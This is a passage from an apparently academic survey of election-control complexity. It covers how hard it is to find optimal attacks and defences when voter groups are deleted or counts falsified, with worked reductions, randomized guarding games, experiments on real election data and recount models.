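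In this election, w has M points and each rival has M − 1, half from other rivals and half from the new candidates. The new candidates have at most (M − 1)/2 points each. As long as any group votes, only the contests between w and the rivals can change. If w beats every rival, w is the sole winner. If w ties with one, that rival has M − 1 + α points and w has no more than that. The attacker therefore again needs a clique of size k, and optimal attack is W[1]-hard for Copeland with any fixed α. For a single triangle, M is 3 and there is one new candidate. At the start, w has 3 points, the rivals have 2 each and the new candidate has 1. If groups 1 and 2 stay deleted, w and rival 12 both have 2 + α.

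## Three candidates and large vote counts

The elections built from Clique have a rival for every edge of the graph, and those built from Hitting Set have one for every set, whereas most ballot papers list far fewer names. These constructions leave open whether the best attack or defence can be found quickly when the number of candidates is small and fixed but the budgets are large. Dey and colleagues show in *A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* that both problems are hard even with three candidates, provided that the vote counts can be very large.

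### Two candidates

When there are only two candidates, every normalised scoring rule has the vector (1, 0), and the Condorcet rule is ordinary majority voting, so one argument covers all the rules. Yin and colleagues showed that optimal defence is easy here. Suppose A leads B in the whole election. The defender guards the k_d groups where A's lead is largest. The attacker then deletes the k_a groups with the next largest leads, stopping early if A leads in none of the remaining groups. A is safe exactly when the deleted leads add up to less than A's total lead.

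No other placement of the guards does better, because moving a guard from a group with a smaller lead to one with a larger lead never increases how much the attacker can reduce A's lead. If A and B start tied, deleting any one group in which their scores differ breaks the tie, so the defender has to guard all such groups.

Optimal attack is just as easy when A starts ahead, because B is the only rival and the single-rival test from the section on scoring rules gives the exact answer.

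### From k-Sum to an election

With a third candidate, each group has two leads, one over each rival, and the defender has to keep both totals positive with the same guards. If the groups that help most against one rival help least against the other, the defender may need to strike an exact balance between them. Exact balance is also the difficulty in k-Sum, the problem of deciding whether some k of n given positive integers add up to exactly M.

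Dey and colleagues turn an instance of k-Sum into an election with three candidates. Let c be the original winner, a and b the two rivals, and M′ a multiple of 8 larger than the sum of the n integers.

- Each integer w becomes a voter group in which c leads a by M′ + w and b by 2M′ − w.
- One fixed group has c trailing a by kM′ + M − 6 and b by 2kM′ − M − 6.
- The budgets are k_d = k and k_a = n + 1, so the attacker can delete every group.

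Suppose that only the fixed group and k of the number groups vote, and that the k integers add up to S. The multiples of M′ cancel, and c's leads are

S − M + 6 over a, and M − S + 6 over b.

A larger sum S increases c's lead over a and reduces its lead over b by the same amount. Both leads are positive only if S differs from the target M by less than 6. Dey and colleagues first multiply all the integers and the target by 8, so any sum other than M differs from M by at least 8. Therefore, c wins exactly when S = M.

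Take the integers 8, 16, 24, 40 and 48, with k = 2, M = 40 and M′ = 144.

| Group | c's lead over a | c's lead over b |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 152 | 280 |
| 16 | 160 | 272 |
| 24 | 168 | 264 |
| 40 | 184 | 248 |
| 48 | 192 | 240 |
| Fixed | −322 | −530 |
| Total | 534 | 774 |

In optimal attack, the attacker deletes the five number groups and leaves the fixed group alone. The defender can then restore two groups. Restoring only one is not enough, since c would still trail both rivals.

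| Restored groups | Sum | c's lead over a | c's lead over b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 24 | 32 | −2 | 14 | a |
| 16 and 24 | 40 | 6 | 6 | c |
| 8 and 40 | 48 | 14 | −2 | b |
| 40 and 48 | 88 | 54 | −42 | b |

The defender saves c by restoring 16 and 24, the only pair that adds up to 40. If the target is 80 instead, c trails a by 362 and b by 490 in the fixed group. No two of the integers add up to 80, so the attack succeeds however the defender responds. The closest pairs are 24 and 48, which leave c 2 points behind a, and 40 and 48, which leave c 2 points behind b.

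The same leads are possible under any scoring rule. The group for w consists of M′ of the three-ballot blocks from the earlier reductions. Of these, w blocks move one point from a to c, and the other M′ − w move one point from b to c. So c gains M′ points while a loses w and b loses M′ − w, and c leads a by M′ + w and b by 2M′ − w. The fixed group is made up of similar blocks.

### Why the vote counts have to be large

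Each number group in the example has 432 voters, but they cast at most six different rankings. The input lists each ranking once with a count, so a group needs at most six entries however many people vote. If the integers in the k-Sum instance have 30 digits, each number group has about 10³⁰ voters or more, but the counts still fit on a few lines.

Listing every ballot separately would take exponentially many steps when the integers are long, so the construction would not be a valid reduction. Reducing from k-Sum with short integers would not help either, because that problem is easy.

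The reduction shows that optimal defence is NP-complete for three candidates under every scoring rule when vote counts are encoded compactly. The problem is therefore para-NP-hard when parameterized by the number of candidates.

Since k_d equals k, and k-Sum is W[1]-hard in k, the same reduction shows that three-candidate defence is W[1]-hard in the defender's budget alone. The search tree for optimal defence still works if the attacker's budget is also small, but in the elections this reduction constructs, the attacker's budget is large enough to delete everything.

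### The Condorcet version

Dey and colleagues prove the same results for the Condorcet rule with McGarvey's pairs of ballots in place of the blocks. One can build the election so that in the group for w, c beats a by 2w votes and b by 2(M′ − w). In the fixed group, c loses to a by 2M − 2 and to b by 2(kM′ − M) − 2. If the fixed group and k number groups with sum S vote, c's margins are

2(S − M) + 2 over a, and 2(M − S) + 2 over b.

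Both of c's margins are 2 when S = M. If S is any other integer, at least one margin is zero or negative, so c is no longer the Condorcet winner. Multiplying by 8 is unnecessary here. In the example, restoring 16 and 24 gives c margins of 2 and 2, while restoring 8 and 40 gives margins of 18 and −14.

### One construction for both orders of play

The attacker gains nothing from moving second in the k-Sum elections, although moving second is usually an advantage. Every number group favours c over both rivals, so deleting one never helps c, and the attacker has enough budget to delete them all. The fixed group favours both rivals. The attacker's best plan is therefore to attack every number group and leave the fixed group in place, whether or not it has seen where the guards are.

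If the defender moves first and guards the groups for 16 and 24, the attacker deletes the other three number groups. If the attacker moves first and deletes all five, the defender restores 16 and 24. The same three groups vote in both cases, and c wins by 6 points. So the order of play doesn't affect whether the defender can save c.

In this election, the defender can save c exactly when the k-Sum instance has a solution. The answer to optimal defence is yes if the defender can save c, and the answer to optimal attack is yes if the defender cannot. Since k-Sum is NP-complete, defence is NP-hard and attack is coNP-hard. Dey and colleagues state both results for three candidates under every scoring rule and the Condorcet rule.

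### Where optimal attack belongs

The reduction from Clique shows that optimal attack is NP-hard. Since the problem is also coNP-hard, it is in neither NP nor coNP unless the two classes are equal. If optimal attack were in NP, every problem in coNP would be too, because it reduces to optimal attack. Similarly, if optimal attack were in coNP, every problem in NP would be in coNP. Complexity theorists generally expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, there isn't always a short proof that a successful plan exists, or that none exists.

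Optimal attack belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, but hardness for NP and coNP is weaker than Σ₂ᵖ-completeness, which would make optimal attack one of the hardest problems in that class. Dey and colleagues do not prove completeness, and no later paper appears to prove it for the deletion of voter groups.

General theorems about attackers and defenders come close. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) turns problems such as Clique, Knapsack and Subset Sum into games. In the two-move version, an attacker blocks a limited number of elements, and the other player must then build a solution without them. For example, the attacker deletes vertices of a graph and the other player looks for a large clique in what remains. The paper shows that such games are Σ₂ᵖ-complete for at least 26 classical problems, as long as reductions between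 the original problems preserve the structure of solutions as well as the yes-or-no answer.

Optimal attack is a different problem from each of these games. The second player in the interdiction games builds a solution from elements that the attacker has left alone, whereas the defender in optimal attack chooses among the groups that the attacker has deleted, and all the other groups vote regardless.

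A direct proof is nevertheless short if it starts from Sub-Subset Sum, which Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* for their own attack problem, where the attacker falsifies counts. The task in Sub-Subset Sum is to decide, given a set X of integers, some of them negative, and a number ℓ, whether one can choose ℓ members of X so that no non-empty selection from those ℓ adds up to zero. This has the form "there is a choice such that for every selection", and Elkind and colleagues prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

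Such an instance becomes an election with three candidates and one group for each integer x, in which c's lead is 4x over a and −4x over b. An extra group brings c's total lead over each rival to 3. The attacker's budget is k_a = ℓ + 1 and the defender's is k_d = ℓ. For X = {3, 5, −2, −8} and ℓ = 3, the leads are as follows.

| Group | c's lead over a | c's lead over b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | −12 |
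| 5 | 20 | −20 |
| −2 | −8 | 8 |
| −8 | −32 | 32 |
| Extra | 11 | −5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

The defender has to restore the extra group if the attacker deletes it. Without that group, c's leads over a and b add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive. With it, c's leads are 3 − 4T and 3 + 4T, where T is the sum of the integers of the groups that stay deleted. Both are positive only if T = 0.

Suppose the attacker deletes the extra group and the groups for 3, 5 and −2. The defender restores the extra group and can restore at most two others, so at least one number group stays deleted. No selection from 3, 5 and −2 sums to zero, so c loses whatever the defender does. If the attacker deletes the group for −8 instead of the one for −2, the defender restores only the extra group. The integers 3, 5 and −8 sum to zero, and c wins by 3.

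An attack on ℓ groups or fewer fails because the defender can restore everything. An attack on the extra group and ℓ number groups succeeds exactly when the integers of those ℓ groups solve the Sub-Subset Sum instance. An attack on ℓ + 1 number groups succeeds only if no selection from their integers adds up to zero, and then any ℓ of those integers also solve the instance. So a successful attack exists exactly when the instance has a solution.

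For other scoring rules, blocks that move points between a and b create the leads in the number groups. The extra group needs some of the same blocks, plus one that moves a point from a to c and another that moves one from b to c. For the Condorcet rule, McGarvey's pairs of ballots give the same margins if c's totals are 2 instead of 3. Optimal attack is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete under all these rules, even with three candidates, when the input lists vote counts compactly.

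This kind of hardness requires budgets that grow with the election. If X has at least 2^ℓ members, one can always solve the Sub-Subset Sum instance by picking integers one at a time. Each new integer must differ from zero, the integers already picked and the negatives of their sums, which are fewer than 2^ℓ values in all. With 1,000 number groups, the attacker in this construction can therefore always succeed if the defender can restore at most nine groups. The W[1]-hardness proof from Clique uses small budgets but requires many rivals.

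### When the tallies are small

The k-Sum elections become easy if the integers are small, although the number of possible replies can still be very large. The defender only needs to track how many groups are in a partial reply and what their integers add up to, not which groups they are. Dynamic programming can therefore avoid repeating work by going through the groups one at a time and listing every total reachable with each number of groups.

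For the integers 8, 16, 24, 40 and 48, the lists grow as follows.

| After considering | Totals from one group | Totals from two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | none |
| 16 | 8, 16 | 24 |
| 24 | 8, 16, 24 | 24, 32, 40 |
| 40 | 8, 16, 24, 40 | 24, 32, 40, 48, 56, 64 |
| 48 | 8, 16, 24, 40, 48 | 24, 32, 40, 48, 56, 64, 72, 88 |

The last list contains 40 but not 80, so the defender can save c when M = 40, but the attack succeeds when M = 80.

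The saving is small here because there are only ten pairs. With 100 integers of at most 1,000 each and k = 50, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 groups, but their totals never exceed 50,000. The lists have at most 51 × 50,001 entries after each group, so filling them for all 100 groups takes about 255 million steps. With 30-digit integers, there can be too many possible totals to list, and the method loses its advantage.

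The same idea works for any election with three candidates if the table records c's lead over each rival instead of a single total. Each further candidate adds another lead to record. Elkind and colleagues use such a table to choose which districts to recount. The number of entries is roughly the number of votes raised to a power that depends on the number of candidates, so it stays polynomial when the number of candidates is fixed and the input lists every ballot.

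Optimal defence with an arbitrary attack budget takes one more idea, because the attacker will delete whichever unguarded groups hurt c most. Let ℓᵢ be c's lead over one rival in group i, and choose any threshold t ≥ 0. Deleting k_a unguarded groups reduces c's lead over that rival by at most

k_a · t + Σ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0), with the sum running over the unguarded groups.

Deleting a group reduces c's lead over a rival by at most t, plus any amount by which c's lead in that group exceeds t. The resulting bound on the total loss is exact if t is the k_a-th largest unguarded lead, or zero if that lead is negative or does not exist. A set of guards is therefore sufficient exactly when, for every rival, some threshold t makes the bound smaller than c's total lead over that rival.

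In the five-station example with two guards and two deletions, A is the original winner and the defender guards stations 3 and 4. Against C, a threshold of 5 gives a bound of 2 × 5 = 10, which is below A's total lead of 35. Against B, a threshold of 35 gives a bound of 2 × 35 + 5 = 75, which is below A's total lead of 80, so A is safe from both rivals.

A dynamic programme can try every combination of thresholds, one for each rival. For each combination, it goes through the groups, tries both guarding and not guarding each one, and records the number of guards used and the running sum for each rival. If the number of candidates is fixed and the tallies are small, there are only polynomially many thresholds and sums, so optimal defence is in P.

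When the number of candidates is fixed and the tallies are small, dynamic programming can find the defender's best reply to a given set of deletions in polynomial time. The deletions therefore serve as a short proof that an attack works, so optimal attack is in NP. This does not show whether the attacker can find those deletions quickly, since there may be exponentially many sets to choose from.

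## Random defences and tests on election data

In the five-station example, one guard cannot save A from an attacker who can close two stations, because the attacker sees where the guard is and attacks elsewhere. The authorities do better if they toss a coin to decide whether to guard station 3 or station 4 and keep the result secret from the attacker. An attack on the guarded station has no effect. Attacking both 3 and 4 therefore always fails, since one of them stays open and A loses only 30 votes of a 35-vote lead over C. The attacks that can succeed combine station 3 or 4 with station 1 or 2, and the guard blocks each of these half the time, so A's chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

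No other way of choosing the guarded station gives A a better chance. The attacker can also toss a coin to decide whether to attack stations 1 and 3 or stations 2 and 4. A single guard blocks at most one of these attacks, so the attacker succeeds at least half the time.

Yin and colleagues study this game for plurality. The defender assigns a probability to each set of at most k_d groups and draws one set to protect. The attacker knows the tallies and the probabilities, but not which set was drawn, and attacks up to k_a groups. Because democratic institutions have to be open about their methods, the attacker might learn the probabilities by seeing where the authorities held audits in past elections, or by running the same software. In *A new game theory algorithm could one day help detect election tampering* (Hall 2017), Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, one of the game's designers, explains the idea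 with two vaults that hold diamonds of very different value. A thief who expects guards at the more valuable vault may target the other one.

The defender wants to maximise the probability p that the original winner w still wins, and a destructive attacker wants to minimise it. Because their aims are exactly opposed, the defender loses nothing if the attacker knows the probabilities. The defender can reach p = 1 only if every set that might be drawn would protect the election on its own, which is possible exactly when the answer to optimal defence is yes. Random draws help when the defender has too few guards to guarantee that w wins.

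### Why the attacker's reply becomes hard

When the attacker knows which groups are guarded, sorting the unguarded groups finds the best attack. When the defence is drawn at random, a single attack has to work against several possible sets of guarded groups, and sorting may give a different list for each. Yin and colleagues prove that deciding whether some attack on k_a groups beats every defence in the draw is NP-complete, even with two candidates. With two candidates and a defence that isn't random, optimal attack and optimal defence are both easy to compute.

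The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed attack by recounting the votes once for each defence in the draw. The hardness proof reduces from Hitting Set. Each of the n elements becomes a voter group in which w leads the only rival, c, by one vote. In one extra group, c leads by n − 1 votes, so w leads by one vote overall. Each set becomes a defence that guards the extra group and every group whose element is not in the set. The attacker's budget is the size allowed for the hitting set.

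Yin and colleagues give an example with the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2} and {3}. So w leads by one vote in each of the first three groups, and c leads by two in the extra group.

| Set | Groups with guards | Groups the attacker can delete |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 and extra | 1 and 2 |
| {3} | 1, 2 and extra | 3 |

An attacker with a budget of two can attack groups 2 and 3. Whichever defence is drawn, exactly one of them is unguarded, and deleting it removes w's one-vote lead. The resulting tie counts as a success. With a budget of one, no attack succeeds against both defences, because no group is unguarded under both.

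In general, an attack beats a defence exactly when it includes at least one group from the corresponding set. It therefore beats all the defences exactly when the attacked groups form a hitting set. Since the attacker's budget equals the size of the hitting set, the proof also shows W[2]-hardness in k_a. The two defences in the example use different numbers of guards, but the construction does not require this. If every set has two elements, as in Vertex Cover, every defence guards n − 1 groups.

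The hardness depends on the draw having many possible defences. Suppose there are two candidates and r defences in the draw. The attacker can sort the groups into at most 2^r classes, according to which defences guard them. Within a class, a group with a larger lead for w is always at least as good a target, so the attacker only has to decide how many groups to attack in each class. For any fixed r, there are polynomially many ways to choose these numbers.

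Yin and colleagues point out that random guards alone make plurality voting much less vulnerable to control, if NP-hardness counts as resistance. They do not rely on this, and develop a method for computing the best way to randomize the guards.

### Solving the game a few strategies at a time

For a small election, a linear programme finds the best draw directly. Let x_s be the probability of defence s, and let W(s, a) be 1 if w wins when defence s meets attack a, and 0 otherwise. The programme chooses the probabilities to maximise p under the condition that

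p ≤ Σ x_s · W(s, a) for every attack a, with the sum running over all defences s.

This programme needs one variable for every defence and one condition for every attack. With 30 groups and five units of budget on each side, there are 142,506 ways to place all the guards and as many full attacks, so a complete table of outcomes has about 20 billion entries.

The double-oracle method avoids listing all of them. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one side's best reply to the other side's current plan.

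1. Start with a few defences and a few attacks.
2. Solve the linear programme for these alone. The solution gives the best draw over the listed defences and also the attacker's best random mix of the listed attacks.
3. Search all possible attacks for the best reply to this draw.
4. Search all possible defences for the best reply to this mix.
5. If either reply does better than the current plan, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

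Here is one possible run on the five-station example, with one guard and two attacks.

| Round | Guards listed | Attacks listed | A's chance in the small game | Reply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 | Attack 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 and 4; 1 and 4 | 0 | Guard 4 |
| 3 | 3; 4 | 3 and 4; 1 and 4 | 1 | Attack 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3; 4 | 3 and 4; 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | ½ | None |

In round 4, the programme draws station 3 or station 4 with equal probability. No attack pushes A's chance below one half, and no other place for the guard raises it against the attacker's mix, so this solves the full game. The method has used two of the five places for the guard and three of the ten pairs of stations. It always stops because each side has a finite number of strategies to add.

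Steps 3 and 4 are both NP-complete, and Yin and colleagues solve them by integer programming, which optimises a linear expression whose variables must be whole numbers. In the attacker's programme, aᵢ is 1 if the attacker targets group i, and z_s is 1 if the attack beats defence s. The programme maximises the sum of x_s · z_s, which is the probability that the attack succeeds. At most k_a of the aᵢ may be 1, and z_s may be 1 only if some rival catches up with w after the unguarded groups under attack are removed. Further variables select this rival separately for each defence, so different rivals may catch up under different defences.

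The last condition, when written out, multiplies variables together, which a linear programme does not allow. A new variable t therefore replaces each product uv of two 0–1 variables, with the conditions t ≤ u, t ≤ v and t ≥ u + v − 1. These force t to be 1 when u and v are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

The defender's programme has the same form, with a variable for each group that can receive a guard and one for each listed attack. A defence blocks an attack only if w still leads every rival, since the attacker succeeds if even one rival catches up.

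Exact integer programmes are slow, so the method starts with a shortcut. It selects a few of the most likely defences whose combined probability exceeds the attacker's current chance of success, then uses sorting to search for an attack on only the groups that none of them guards. Any successful attack found this way beats all those defences, so it improves on the current plan. A similar shortcut searches for better defences. The exact programmes run only when the shortcuts find nothing, so the final answer is still optimal.

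Constructive attacks complicate the game because the attacker wants v to win and the defender wants w to win, so both fail if a third candidate wins. Yin and colleagues approximate the best random defence by solving two simpler games, one in which the attacker only wants w to lose and one in which the defender only wants v to lose. The first gives a lower bound on w's chance of winning, and the second gives an upper bound. The better of the two resulting defences was optimal in all but one of 1,500 random elections.

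### How well random guards did

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with random tallies and with data from two presidential elections. In the random elections, each candidate's tally in each group was a number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Most tests had ten groups and four candidates. One side had a budget of two while the other side's budget varied, and further tests varied the number of groups or candidates. Each result was the probability that w survived the attacker's best reply, averaged over 101 elections.

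The optimal draw was compared with two simpler defences, called Random and Greedy. Random gives every possible set of guards the same probability. Greedy always guards the groups where w has the largest lead over the next candidate. In the five-station example with one guard, Random gives A a chance of 2/5, compared with 1/2 for the optimal draw. Greedy gives A no chance, because the attacker knows where the guard will be.

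The optimal draw beat both alternatives in every setting, usually by a wide margin. Earlier tests by Yin and colleagues, with 30 groups and five candidates, had the same outcome. Part of the margin over Greedy comes from the test's design. A fixed defence fails completely against an attacker who knows it unless it stops every attack, so Greedy scores zero in every election it does not fully protect.

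The random tallies also produce close races. With ten groups and four candidates, the winner's average lead over the runner-up is roughly 67 votes, which is less than a single group can contribute. These results do not carry over directly to real elections, because polling stations differ in size and neighbouring ones often vote alike.

The French data came from a published voting experiment during the 2002 presidential election, with 2,597 votes for 16 candidates in six districts. On these data, the optimal draw gained even more than it did on random tallies. In one extreme case, the attacker's chance of success fell from 1 to nearly 0. For constructive attacks, Yin and colleagues averaged the results over attacks supporting each of the 15 losing candidates, and the optimal draw again performed much better.

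The third data set covered the 12 largest districts of Michigan in the 2016 US presidential election. Hall reports that the team chose Michigan because of a suspicious swing in its vote. The tests took the tallies as given and measured how well guards would hold up against a simulated attack; they did not look for tampering. Only two candidates had enough votes to matter, so constructive and destructive attacks were the same. The optimal draw again beat both alternatives. With two candidates, sorting already finds a complete defence whenever one exists, so the draw can only have helped when there were too few guards for a complete defence.

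The double-oracle method became much faster than the full linear programme as the number of groups or guards grew. The shortcuts usually added rounds but made each one far shorter. For constructive attacks, the team first tried a still simpler defence. They guarded the groups where some other candidate leads v by the most, then checked whether v could still overtake that candidate. With 20 groups and seven guards, this almost always stopped v, so they rarely had to solve the harder game.

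The defender may also not know the tallies exactly. Yin and colleagues modelled this with 60 possible versions of the votes, where only the attacker knows which is true. A defender who planned with six or fewer sampled versions did almost as well as possible. In most cases, the defence still did better than Random and Greedy when the tallies contained random errors.

### A simple fixed defence

Dey and colleagues tested whether a defender who moves first can find a good set of groups to guard without a search tree or an integer programme. For each rival, their greedy method lists the k_d groups where the winner's lead over that rival is largest. It then guards the k_d groups that appear on the most lists.

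*A Parameterized Perspective on Protecting Elections* used 1,000 generated elections, with five candidates and 12,000 voters in 12 equal groups, and applied the plurality, veto and Borda rules. The attacker's budget was always 12 − k_d, where k_d is the number of guarded groups, so the attacker could delete every unguarded group. In the first model, each voter ranked the candidates at random. In the second, 40% of voters ranked one fixed candidate first, another 40% ranked a second fixed candidate first, and both groups ranked the other candidates at random. The remaining 20% ranked all the candidates at random.

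The greedy method was optimal in more than 70% of cases. A failure counted as optimal if no choice of guards would have worked, so this figure is not the share of elections the method saved. Dey and colleagues identified those unsavable elections by brute force, which is quick at this size because there are only 924 ways to place six guards. The search tree for optimal defence could have 46,656 leaves.

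When the greedy method failed although a defence existed, Dey and colleagues tried guarding k_d groups at random. With both budgets at six, a random choice worked about 5% of the time in the first model and slightly more often in the second. Even this low success rate is useful, because the defender can use sorting to check quickly whether a set of guarded groups works, and can keep drawing until one does. If 5% of the possible sets protect a particular election, the probability that 100 random draws all fail is 0.6%.

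Both models produce very close elections. Under plurality, the winner leads the runner-up by an average of about 33 votes out of 12,000 in the first model and about 25 in the second. A larger, more typical lead would be easier to defend.

These experiments and the simulations of Li and colleagues all test defence, with the defender moving first. None tests optimal attack, which is the W[1]-hard problem. Elections of this size would be too small to show its difficulty. With 12 groups, each group is either left alone, attacked and restored, or attacked and not restored, so there are at most 3¹² = 531,441 combinations of an attack and a reply, which a computer can check almost instantly.

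### Is worst-case hardness a protection?

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so the elections an attacker meets may be much easier than those in the proofs. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason for studying guards, noting that solvers often handle large instances of NP-hard problems such as satisfiability. Dey and colleagues add that many hard control problems have good heuristics or approximations, or exact algorithms that are fast in realistic cases.

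The best evidence for this objection concerns manipulation by the voters themselves. In *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, Walsh (2010) studied two voting rules that are NP-hard to manipulate, veto with weighted votes and single transferable voting. Single transferable voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots. Walsh drew votes from several random models, including ones in which voters tend to agree, and from real voting records. In almost all of the many millions of elections tested, a computer easily found a successful manipulation or proved that there was none.

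Walsh also looked at how the chance of a successful manipulation changes as the election changes. In satisfiability, the hardest instances cluster around a sharp jump from solvable to unsolvable formulas. Many of the transitions Walsh found were smooth, as they often are in easy problems. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves that, for a broad class of voting rules, the transition is smooth as a coalition of manipulators grows, if voters choose their ballots independently from the same distribution. A smooth transition suggests that manipulation is easy in practice but does not prove it. Neither work deals with deleting groups of voters.

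One reply is that worst-case results have to come first. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* argues that it is pointless to ask how often a problem is hard if it is in P, and that average-case hardness is even more difficult to prove than worst-case hardness. This justifies studying worst-case hardness, but it does not show that an NP-hard attack is hard to plan in an actual election. The same paper also defends NP-hardness as a barrier because the attackers in many settings are software agents with limited computing power. That argument is weak if the agents can use an integer-programming solver like the one Yin and colleagues ran on a laptop.

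A stronger reply is that heuristics also have provable limits. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can be wrong on only polynomially many inputs of each length. Even a heuristic that made somewhat more errors would have consequences that complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

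But a heuristic can make far more errors than this and still be right almost always. For example, Hemaspaandra and Williams take an NP-complete problem and pad each input of length m with 1s until it is longer than m². The padded problem is still NP-complete, but a heuristic that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2^√n inputs of length n, because at most that many are correctly padded. For n = 100, that is at most 1,024 errors among about 10³⁰ inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out a heuristic that almost never fails, and it does not show which inputs real elections produce.

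More recently, researchers have studied whether computational complexity still protects elections when the attacker accepts a less than perfect plan. Bui and colleagues, in the August 2026 version of their paper, show that many NP-hard control problems are also hard to approximate. Schierreich lists other ways around the protection, such as faster exponential algorithms and restrictions on voters' preferences. For example, many attacks become easy to compute if voters and candidates can be placed on a single left–right scale, although real elections rarely fit this pattern.

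Schierreich also raises the possibility that quantum computers will weaken the protection that computational hardness provides. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to attack ten groups out of 100, so a quantum search for an optimal attack would need only about four million steps, each including a check of the defender's replies. This would halve the exponent in the running time of brute force, but the exponent would still grow with k_a.

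W[1]-hardness answers one version of the objection, that real attackers have small budgets and small-budget instances might all be easy. But it is a worst-case result, and its proof uses elections with a rival for every edge of a graph. When there are few serious candidates, an attacker can try the single-rival test, which can miss some attacks but is exact in a two-candidate race.

The linear programme for random guards gives a probability of survival that holds against the best possible attack, so the defence does not depend on the attacker's problem being hard. Hall quotes Vorobeychik as saying that the work assumes the worst case, in which attackers have an algorithm like the team's own.

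## Falsified counts and recounts

Falsifying the count at a polling station can help an attacker more than closing the station. At station 4 of the five-station example, A has 35 votes, B has 30 and C has 5. Closing the station lowers A's total lead over C by 30 votes. Reporting all 70 votes there for C lowers it by 100, and C wins the election by 235 votes to A's 170. An attacker who can only close stations must close two to make C win. If the authorities can undo one attack, that attacker must close three, but falsifying the counts at stations 3 and 4 is enough.

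Elkind and colleagues study falsified counts in *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots* (2019; journal version 2021), the paper that introduced Sub-Subset Sum. In their model, the voter groups are districts, and the attacker wants a chosen candidate p to win. The attacker can change reported votes in at most k_a districts, up to a limit set for each district, but cannot change the number of voters. The defender sees the changes and can demand recounts, which restore the true votes, in at most k_d of the changed districts. A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, so there is always a single winner.

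Recounts are expensive, which is why k_d is limited. Elkind and colleagues report that the Democratic Party paid $730,000 for a statewide manual recount in the 2004 race for governor of Washington, which its candidate won. In 2016, the fee to start a recount in Wisconsin was $3.5 million. A recount also does little good if the attacker has burned down the polling station or bribed the voters.

### The best candidate still attainable

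When k_d recounts are not enough to restore the true winner, the defender elects the candidate with the most true votes among those who can win after k_d recounts. The attack succeeds if that candidate is p.

The attacker can exploit this aim by taking votes away from p. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 12 districts, in which the attacker can falsify two and the defender can recount one.

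| District | True votes | Reported votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 for p | 6 for b |
| 2 | 3 for a | 3 for p |
| 3 to 8 | 1 for a in each | Unchanged |
| 9 to 12 | 1 for b in each | Unchanged |

The true totals are 9 votes for a, 6 for p and 4 for b. The next table gives the totals after each possible reply by the defender.

| Recounted | a | b | p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 3 | b |
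| District 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | p |
| District 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | b |

The defender cannot make candidate a win, and p has more true votes than b, so the defender recounts district 1 and elects p. An attacker who only moves votes to p cannot succeed in this election, because with one recount the defender can always leave a with at least 8 votes and p with at most 7.

### Counting voters or counting districts

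Elkind and colleagues study two versions of plurality. *Plurality over voters* adds up the votes from all districts, as most US states do when they elect a governor. Under *plurality over districts*, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins that district's whole weight, and the candidate with the largest total weight wins. US presidential elections work roughly like this, with states as the districts.

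The same attack can fail under one version and succeed under the other. Suppose districts 1 and 2 have seven voters each, all voting for a, and districts 3, 4 and 5 have three voters each, all voting for b. Nobody votes for p, but the tie-breaking order is p, a, b. Each district's weight is the square of its number of voters, so the weights are 49, 49, 9, 9 and 9. The attacker can falsify two districts and the defender can recount one.

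If the attacker reports all the votes in districts 1 and 2 for p, the defender's best reply is to recount one of them.

| | a | b | p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True votes | 14 | 9 | 0 | a |
| Votes after one recount | 7 | 9 | 7 | b |
| True weight | 98 | 27 | 0 | a |
| Weight after one recount | 49 | 27 | 49 | p |

Under plurality over voters, p loses to b. No other attack works either. If the attacker falsifies at most one of the two large districts, the defender can recount it and restore all 14 votes to a. If the attacker falsifies both but moves fewer votes to p, p has even fewer than 7 votes after a recount.

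Under plurality over districts, p ties with a and wins because of the tie-breaking order. The attack depends on the squared weights, which give large districts more influence than their share of the voters. If each weight were the number of voters, b would win after the recount with a total weight of 9, against 7 each for p and a, as under plurality over voters.

### Why the attack is hard without a defender

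If nobody can demand a recount and the attacker only wants the true winner w to lose, sorting still finds the best attack. If the attacker can change every vote in a district with n voters, reporting them all for a rival c lowers w's lead over c by n plus w's original lead over c in that district. For each rival, the best attack falsifies the k_a districts where this sum is largest. In the five-station example, the sums for C are 140, 115, 115, 100 and 65, so station 1 is the best one to falsify, although closing it would lower A's lead over C by only 5.

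But the attacker in this model wants p to win, so the same districts must put p ahead of every rival. Electing a chosen candidate by deleting groups is hard for the same reason. Elkind and colleagues prove that the attack under plurality over voters is NP-hard with three candidates and no recounts, even if the attacker can change every vote in the chosen districts. They reduce from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some non-empty selection from a list of integers adds up to zero.

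Given ℓ integers, let k_a = ℓ and let y be twice their largest absolute value. The construction has three kinds of districts.

- The district for an integer x has 2y + 4x votes for a and 2y − 4x for b.
- Each of ℓ − 1 balanced districts has 2y votes for a and 2y for b.
- Smaller districts, with at most 2y voters each, bring a and b to 6yℓ votes each and give p a single vote.

For the integers 1, 2, −3 and 5, y is 10 and the attacker can falsify four districts.

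| District | a | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer 1 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Integer 2 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
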